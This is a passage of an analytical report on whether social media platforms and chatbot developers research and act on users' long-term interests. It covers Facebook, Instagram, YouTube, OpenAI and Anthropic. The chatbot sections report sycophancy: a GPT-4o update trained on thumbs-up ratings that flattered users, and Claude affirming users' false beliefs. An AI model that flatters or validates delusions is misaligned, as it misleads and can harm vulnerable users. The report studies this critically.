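This is a clear case of a company studying its users over months and acting on the result. But the research covered only people's patience with ads, which is a small part of what they want. The finding also may not apply to feeds, since Facebook users in the browser-extension experiment described earlier hardly reacted when most of their ads disappeared.

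Quality filters on feeds have produced similar reversals. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. In both cases, a decision based on the first month's engagement would have favored removing the filters.

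Facebook's data team found the same pattern with notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the team's account, describes a test in which some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. One way to choose them was to predict which ones people would rate five out of five in a survey. Visits fell at first. The team suspected that more satisfied people would eventually come back without prompting, so it kept the test running for a year. By then the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more than the others. The quoted passage gives no figure for the gain.

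Instagram has since reduced its notifications too. The team estimated how much activity each notification added, because targeting by predicted clicks would favour people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that this allowed Instagram to send far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes how demoting repetitive notifications reduced the number further and raised the click rate. The higher rate proves little by itself, because it can rise even when total clicks fall. If Instagram drops the five least interesting of ten daily notifications and daily clicks fall from 2 to 1.5, the click rate rises from 20% to 30%.

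In each case the company did better, or at least no worse, by annoying people less. The research was slow, however, and a team whose managers judge it every quarter has little reason to start a year-long test. Hohnhold and colleagues had so few completed studies that they joked about having "extremely small data at Google". Maystre, Russo and Zhao, in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, mention organisational as well as statistical obstacles to optimising for results that arrive weeks or months later.

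### Asking people about posts

Platforms also use what Cunningham and colleagues call non-engagement signals. These include quality scores for each post, settings that let users block or reduce certain content, and surveys. They consider surveys about a single item the most promising, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Only a small random sample of users sees the question. The company then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and adds the prediction to its ranking formula.

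Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, so the industry does not look only at clicks. Predictions of how any one person will answer are poor, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that its model explains about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still improve a feed when a company applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

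Facebook also learned from users' clicks on the small cross that dismisses a post. Users give negative feedback about 0.5% as often as positive reactions, so it would have little effect on a system that only counts responses. But when Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, scores on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

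The review's abstract states that item surveys can increase retention further, but their commercial benefit is less certain than this suggests. In the body, several unnamed platforms report that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence. A correlation is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who enjoy a platform may both rate its posts highly and return more often.

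Abandoning engagement ranking without replacing it has a clear commercial cost. When researchers gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The chronological feed also showed Facebook users 70% more material from untrustworthy sources, because the normal ranking included quality filters as well as predictions of engagement. For a platform trying to serve people better, a different mix of signals looks more promising than no ranking.

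### What a return visit can and cannot show

Most of the successful long tests measured retention or something close to it. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022), a study at Google, also focuses on whether people come back. It acknowledges that researchers are still working out how to define a good long-term experience.

Return visits are better evidence of what users value than clicks are. Someone who clicks is reacting to a headline already on her screen, whereas someone who opens the app a month later has had time to find out what it is like. Clickbait attracts clicks, but Facebook's two-year test suggests that it leads to fewer return visits. Notifications also look better if a company counts clicks for a month than if it counts visits for a year.

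But a company can raise retention without making users better off, by pestering people who meant to stay away or by making it tedious to leave. People may also come back only because everybody else does. Suppose a student's social life is worth 0 to her while she and all her friends use an app. If she alone quits, she misses invitations and the value drops to −5. If they all quit, they spend more time together and the value rises to +3 for each of them. She and her friends will all keep opening the app every day, so retention is perfect even though they would all be better off without it.

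An A/B test would not reveal this. If the company took the app away from a few randomly chosen students, they would be worse off, and the company would conclude that the app was good for them. To find the gain of 3, it would have to take the app away from whole schools and compare them with schools that kept it.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes the more demanding target of serving people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It suggests that platforms identify these by asking people directly what they want, using surveys, or relying on actions that take thought. These preferences are close to reflective preferences, and a platform could use its retention data to check whether it can afford to serve them. If people who get the feed they say they want keep coming back, the company has no commercial reason to refuse, but if they visit less, it has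 to choose between providing that feed and keeping those visits.

### When Facebook measured well-being

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which in practice gave more weight to posts people were likely to comment on or share. The company said the change was for its users' good, so this is a fair case for testing whether Facebook checked such claims.

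Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people that compared users with a group who had gone without the meaningful social interactions (MSI) changes for six months. The survey found no difference in general well-being. Another internal test found that MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If that increase was relative, it would raise a share of 20% to 20.1%.

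The well-being result makes a substantial average benefit or harm from MSI unlikely. If half of the 100,000 came from each group, the survey would usually have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the gain outside researchers found when people quit Facebook for four weeks. But the comparison leaves out any effect on what people write. If publishers wrote more angry posts after learning that these attracted comments, people in both groups would have seen them. The average can also hide large effects on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos.

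Facebook kept MSI, and the survey gave it no strong reason to drop it. In 2021 it partly reversed the change by no longer using the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it. Leaked internal analyses had found that highly engaging political and health content was low quality. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they treat these subjects differently. Facebook did eventually give engagement less weight, but only for a subject on which it faced a great deal of public criticism.

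The MSI results also suggest an innocent reason why platforms seldom use well-being to guide product decisions, which is that the effects are hard to measure. Ranking changes typically move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even after months. To detect an effect of 0.05 reliably, a company needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group, and for an effect of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. One internal Facebook document called measures of users' sentiment "too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." This is a good reason not to survey people about every change of colour or wording, but it doesn't justify skipping a yearly survey about the product as a whole, which a company with billions of users could easily afford.

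Facebook's 2020 "good for the world" survey asked users about individual posts. On average, they judged the most widely seen posts, especially those in the top 1–2% by reach, more harshly than other posts, even though reach is the usual commercial standard of success. Mark Zuckerberg had publicly acknowledged a similar conflict in 2018, when he wrote that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

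Facebook intended the survey to support models that would demote such posts. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how strongly Facebook used these models or how they affected the number of visits, so their review does not show whether Facebook put a commercial target ahead of the finding.

Both the MSI and the "good for the world" results reached the public through leaked documents. In Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a high-ranking data analyst at Meta, Facebook's parent company, testifies that the company should not release its user research because he saw during a famous leak how people could misinterpret and misrepresent it.

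The analyst has a point, at least about the "good for the world" survey. People answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it. Former employees have also claimed that Facebook chose its wording because the answers correlated with existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can search for an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. The survey may therefore reflect what Facebook's staff wanted to demote as well as what users wanted to see. But publishing the questions and the data would do more to correct misreadings than keeping them secret.

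### Hidden likes

Instagram's experiments with hiding like counts show how a company can act on a finding with almost no effect. Its researchers found that hiding the counts reduced reports of negative social comparison, such as feeling less attractive or popular than others, by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. Instagram then let people choose whether to hide the counts.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, according to which 0.72% of people hide like counts when they have to turn the setting on, while 35% leave them hidden when that is the default. The default therefore changed the share of people with hidden like counts by a factor of almost 50. According to another internal document, young people rarely change their settings and feel overwhelmed when they try to adjust their notifications.

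Meta could reasonably reply that the benefit was small and that most people wanted to see the counts, since 65% turned them back on. This is probably right for adults, but it is less convincing for the third of people who would have left the counts hidden, most of whom never made a choice. And if hardly anyone knows an optional setting exists, its use is weak evidence of what people want on reflection.

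### The study that Meta stopped

The most serious allegation concerns a 2020 study called Project Mercury. It comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who deactivated Facebook, and those who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

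The brief alleges that Meta then stopped further work, published nothing, and internally dismissed the results as a product of the "existing media narrative" about the company. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group that reprinted the news report, adds that one employee privately insisted the conclusions were valid. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reports that another employee worried that silence would resemble the tobacco industry hiding what it knew about cigarettes. The brief also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Dawn's early version of the story says the study also covered Instagram, but later versions mention only Facebook.

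Meta denies that it buried anything. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* reports that Stone also called the work a pilot for a larger project and said it had found only that quitting made people feel better if they already thought Facebook harmed them.

The objection is reasonable, because people know when they have quit Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Outside experiments in which people deactivate their accounts have the same problem. To reduce it, Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether only those who expected to feel better did. It could also have tested parts of the product without telling people which version they had, as it did with MSI. By Meta's own account, it ran the pilot but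 not the larger study. Flaws in a pilot are a reason to improve the larger study, and Stone's reply does not explain why the company dropped it.

Employees' messages are weak evidence of what executives were thinking, so they can't settle whether Meta stopped the work because it disliked the answer. Jacobs, in *Meta shut down an internal study*, reports a broader allegation from the same brief, that concern about growth often blocked tests of more restrictive safety features. Meta says that the plaintiffs have taken its documents out of context and that its safety tools are broadly effective. It has also asked the court to strike the underlying documents and is contesting how much of them the public may see, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the claims.

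### What the 2026 trials added

Three trials in 2026 ended in two verdicts and a settlement, none of which establishes whether the Project Mercury results were sound. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that in March a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. The jury found that the companies had deliberately built addictive products, and that executives knew this and failed to protect young users. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app," and Google said that YouTube is not a social media site.

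The jurors saw internal messages. In one, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), an Instagram employee wrote "We're basically pushers." The message shows that somebody at the company was worried, but it is not a research finding. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to Lima-Strong's *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (2026), that case depended on misleading statements about safety and focused heavily on sexual predators. It therefore has little bearing on what Meta knew about its users' preferences.

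The third trial, brought by a group of states, opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta settled before Zuckerberg was due to testify, so the public did not get to hear him questioned about internal research. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had already testified that Meta consistently put profit first. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

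In a separate case in Tennessee, a former Facebook safety executive told the jury that Meta's definition of "problematic use" is deficient and suffers from a lack of data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. A current safety executive said she could not rule out that addiction occurs on Instagram, but believed there was no evidence of anything beyond problematic use, according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. These statements are compatible, because executives can truthfully say they have seen no evidence of addiction if their company has not collected the data that would reveal it.

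Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports a similar allegation, based on newly unredacted documents, that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. Meta also allegedly aimed to get academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health. If this is accurate, it is a clear case of underinvestment, because Meta refused work that its own researchers wanted to do.

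The cases also show that written findings of harm can become expensive for a company. The settlement is worth about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta's internal studies have supplied much of the plaintiffs' evidence in lawsuits of this kind. But the testimony about missing data suggests that plaintiffs will also use a company's ignorance against it.

The settlement requires some changes that Meta had not made on its own. Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit* lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, an overnight block, an optional feed without personalised ranking for teenagers, and hidden like counts on minors' posts. The daily limit could fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt similar measures. This condition suggests why a platform might not act on a sound finding. If only one platform limits teenagers'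 use, some of them will switch to a rival's app.

### Which studies become public

The cases are hard to sort by outcome, partly because a company can use a result without publishing it. The table sorts them according to the best reading of the public record.

| Study | Outcome | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Google: fewer ads on phones | Published and used | Company authors |
| YouTube: demoting tabloid-style videos | Published and used | Company engineer |
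| Facebook: fewer notifications | Published, probably used | Company authors |
| Facebook: removing quality filters | Unpublished; the filters stayed | Leak and a journalist's book |
| Facebook: MSI and well-being | Unpublished; no change followed directly | Leak |
| Facebook: "good for the world" | Unpublished; meant for ranking, extent of use unclear | Leak |
| Instagram: hiding like counts | Published; mostly unused until the settlement | Company release, press and lawsuit |
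| Meta: Project Mercury pilot | Unpublished and unused | Lawsuit |
| Meta: the larger deactivation study | Not done | Lawsuit and Meta's reply |
| Meta: other research on teenagers' health | Not done, allegedly | Lawsuit |

Most of the findings that companies clearly used raised revenue or retention, while most of those about well-being went unpublished or changed little. Companies may neglect research that benefits only their users, but the pattern could also come from the sources in the last column. Company authors like to describe decisions that were good for everyone, whereas whistleblowers and lawyers look for evidence of wrongdoing. Together, these sources would produce much the same table even if most research on well-being led to improvements that were never publicized.

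Suppose a platform has run 1,000 studies of its users, acted on 700 and ignored 300. Its staff publish 2% of those it acted on, and leaks and lawsuits expose 10% of those it ignored. The public hears about 14 successes and 30 failures, and concludes that the platform ignores about two-thirds of what it learns. If the percentages were reversed, the public would hear about 70 successes and 6 failures, and would admire the same platform.

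Some sources are more selective than others. A legal brief contains the passages that help one side. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, written by critics of Meta, points to a catalogue of 31 internal studies that leaks and litigation have exposed, so even someone who read the whole catalogue would learn little about the company's other research. The large leak behind many of the findings in Cunningham and colleagues' review is less one-sided, since it also includes null results and a few results favorable to Facebook. Company authors also have little reason to write about a year-long test in which treating users better lost money.

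Selection matters less for claims that something happened at all, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a platform can stop a study of well-being, or offer a safety feature in a form that fewer than 1% of people use. Finding out how often this happens would require a list of all the studies a company proposed, including those it turned down. The settlement between Meta and the states provides for an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information, who could in principle compile such a list. The deal still needed a judge's approval when they announced it.

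## Company records: chatbot developers

Chatbot developers have left a shorter public record than the social media platforms. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people so heavily. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on most points but differ on how clearly staff had seen the problem before the release.

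### How the update came to flatter

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal determines how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

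OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers can show how changes that seem harmless separately add up. Suppose an honest answer about a bad business plan originally earned 0.5 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.3 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead. Suppose also that the model flattered half the time before this training, and that the penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour has a weight of 0.1. It would then flatter less than 1% of the time under the old recipe and 73% of the time with all three changes. Engineers who tested each change separately would see a rate of only about 5%, which would give them little cause for concern.

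In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The model's hidden instructions may also have been part of the cause. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted these instructions, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". The replacement instructions told it to avoid flattery. An OpenAI model designer also said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Developers can fix a badly worded instruction in minutes, without the retraining that a badly chosen reward requires.

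### A good test result and a bad feeling

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH seemed slightly off. According to OpenAI, they worried mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had seemed too eager to validate users and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss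 sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate if the staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but did not record it as a test result. The difference still matters because managers can more easily overrule a vague unease than a named defect, especially one that violates OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave.

OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy that could settle the question, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and had already run the month-long trial with MIT described earlier, but this work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

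OpenAI's A/B test gives some reason to doubt that retention will correct the faults of approval ratings. Facebook found that sending fewer notifications eventually led to more return visits, but OpenAI's users both approved more of the flattering model's responses and came back to it more from day to day. A longer test might have reversed this result if users grew tired of the praise, or confirmed it if enough of them kept coming back for it.

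### What the rollback left in place

After OpenAI released the HH version of its model to all users, the most vocal ones hated it. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to change how it releases models. It would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' judgement, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. This promise bears most directly on value learning,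 because OpenAI could keep it only by finding out how people felt well after a conversation had ended. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

The rollback was only partial. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. GG probably was more balanced than HH, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding, and GG remained the default until August.

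Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases do not show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. OpenAI could not have known how often either, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

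In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In a sample of conversations after the release, OpenAI found that 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The figures do not show what caused these signs. OpenAI had not been collecting such figures in the spring.

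### "Code Orange"

Some users complained that the safer model was colder, and a few felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

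OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, and a growth target of 5% is modest enough to meet by fixing bugs or answering faster. But people also return out of habit, as they do to social media. To distinguish healthy from unhealthy engagement, OpenAI would need a measure that can fall while engagement rises, such as the share of users who say a month later that they are glad of the time they spent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a target for daily users but none for a measure like this.

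The personality menu is easier to defend because it leaves the decision to the user, as a bedtime setting does, and many people want a warmer assistant for ordinary reasons. But it gives the least protection to people who are already attached to the assistant, since they can be expected to choose the version that suits their attachment.

### What Claude's users rated highly

OpenAI had relied on thumbs-up ratings without knowing what they rewarded. Anthropic later examined the same kind of rating for its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with Claude were leading people away from reality or from their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

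The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she believes false things, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values. This standard is close to reflective preference. But a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. If a woman asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend and sends each one unchanged, she has handed over decisions that depend on her values, whether or not she later regrets it. Patients who defer to a doctor do something similar, and they often benefit.

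The researchers used 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model rated the rest on each type of potential, from none to severe, and checked the worrying ones for signs that the potential had become real, such as an expression of regret. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for severe action distortion, and the other figures come from the paper.

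| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a distorted belief took hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user acted against her values | 0.018% |

Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user, and much less often by inventing facts. For example, some people suspected that relatives or the police were stalking them, and Claude emphatically told them they were right. Potential was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

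These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would have met that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. Small errors can also distort the rates of rare events. If the model wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the reported severe cases of belief distortion would be false alarms. The model probably missed some cases too, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Sharma and colleagues warn that their results give a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

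To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where a user had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average where a user had acted against their own values.

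The ratings were therefore informative once users had noticed the harm. Many of the conversations in which people had acted against their values contained signs of regret. One user, for example, wrote that she should have listened to her intuition. But a user whom a chatbot has just convinced that her neighbours are spying on her has no reason to complain yet. A company could get much better information from the same two buttons by asking users again after the advice had had time to work or fail.

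The comparison has weaknesses. People who leave ratings are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The share of worrying conversations rose during 2025, especially around June, shortly after Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models caused the increase or whether different people had begun to leave feedback.

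They also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest left the share of disempowering ones roughly unchanged. So the reward model neither favoured disempowering answers, as users' ratings did, nor discouraged them.

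To its credit, Anthropic published an unflattering finding about its own product. It is less clear whether the company acted on it. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically, but they do not report that Anthropic has done either.

### Who pays for chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that the ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, and that OpenAI says they are separate from the chatbot's answers and do not influence them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) gives the ad business a run rate of $1 billion a year, which is recent sales scaled up to twelve months. By October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers and sold ads in 83 countries, according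 to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, quotes the chief financial officer's claim of a $3 billion run rate for advertising. The chief financial officer based that figure on a single day, Cyber Monday, and asked people not to take it too seriously. Even that would be 6% of the company's revenue. The rest comes mainly from subscriptions and businesses that use its models.

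The type of advertising also affects OpenAI's incentives. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* reports an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an advertisement, and says that ads appear when a user seems ready to buy something. If so, the business is more like search advertising than advertising in a social media feed. A conversation about a television series would earn OpenAI little directly, while a question about mattresses would earn it more. OpenAI therefore has less reason than Facebook to prolong every session, though it still gains if people get into the habit of asking ChatGPT first. It also has a reason to study what people are about to buy, which is a narrow part of what they want.

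Anthropic sells no advertising. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, describes no plan to start. Of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year, $13.1 billion came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*. The rest came from subscriptions.

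Metered prices don't guarantee against padding, because unnecessary steps bring in more money, at least until customers compare bills. But customers see their bills, and the company warns in its prospectus that many of them can cut their use at short notice. This protection is weaker when the customer runs its own consumer app, because that customer may profit from long conversations and gladly pay for them.

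Individual users matter to Anthropic too. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's prospectus, which calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home tend to recommend it at work. A company that earns most of its money from businesses can therefore still want individuals to enjoy using its products. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that the effects of its products on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood".

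Anthropic's promise to stay free of advertising may not last. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* points out that Netflix and Snap also resisted advertising for years, and that Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. Anthropic's pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, but the company says it will keep building features that help people find and buy products. The advertising specialists who predict that Anthropic will reverse its position have an obvious interest in that outcome, though the precedents are real.

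The record on companion apps is much thinner. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Replika built artificial friends on an OpenAI model in 2020. Many users fell in love with them, and when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, some wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's staff argued over whether this was dangerous or a matter for adults to decide. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The case shows that a company can profit from users' attachment without any advertising, but the account relies on a few people's memories of one app and doesn't cover what Replika learned from its users.

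The table applies the economic arguments from earlier in this report to each source of income. The last column is an inference about motives and does not describe what any company has studied.

| Source of income | The company earns more when | Research it has reason to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | People ask about things they might buy | Which users will respond to which offer |
| Flat subscription | People keep paying but cost little to serve | Why subscribers cancel |
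| Metered use by businesses | Customers run more work through the model | Which tasks the model does well enough to sell |
| Companion app | People stay attached | What makes a companion hard to leave |

### From users to revenue

In December 2026, OpenAI replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as its main measure of success. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff about the change in a memo. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares in 2027. Its revenue in November was nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

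Time-discounted revenue is expected future income, with less weight given to money that arrives later. At a discount rate of 20% a year, $120 due in twelve months counts as $100 today. In principle, this measure is a better guide to users' interests than the number of weekly users, in which someone who will quit next month counts the same as someone who will stay for years. Research that gives people lasting help would raise time-discounted revenue, provided they pay for the benefit or keep coming back because of it.

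In practice, the memo may discourage that research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says Brockman wanted most projects to have short horizons, such as six months, because two years is a very long time in AI. He made exceptions for long-term investments such as drug development. Facebook's test of notifications took a year, so it would not have fit a six-month horizon.

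The new measure also gives less weight to people who don't pay. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million subscribed. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build new capabilities for people who could afford them before it could offer them to everyone, and that their money would help make the capabilities cheaper. That may eventually benefit everyone, but if a study of lonely users mostly concerned people on the free plan, its sponsor at OpenAI would now have to explain how the study would earn money.

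### Does the source of income change the research?

Advertising did not cause the GPT-4o episode, because OpenAI showed its first advertisements ten months later. At the time, its revenue came from subscribers and businesses, and Turley's product team was already tracking how often people returned. Cheng and colleagues also found flattery in models from several companies with different sources of revenue, so doing without advertising evidently does not prevent it.

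It is much harder to say whether income from business customers reduces the problem. OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy three years after Anthropic had one, and Anthropic later published the disempowerment study. This fits the theory that companies with business customers have more reason to look for such faults. But OpenAI helped to run the trial with MIT and published its counts of users in distress. The two companies also differ in their founders, their customers and what people use their products for. With only two companies and so many differences between them, nobody can attribute the contrast in their records to the source of income.

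Outsiders also see only the research that each company decides to release. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's own questions. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data, which is a modest start but addresses the right problem.

OpenAI could make a fairer comparison with the instructions Sharma and colleagues wrote for their rating model, which they published so that others could apply them elsewhere. It could run the same analysis on ChatGPT conversations from before and after February 2026, and compare the plans that carry advertising with those that don't. Because advertising is spreading gradually from country to country, OpenAI could also compare countries with and without it. But if every plan and country uses the same model, these comparisons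 would miss any effect of advertising on how OpenAI trains that model.

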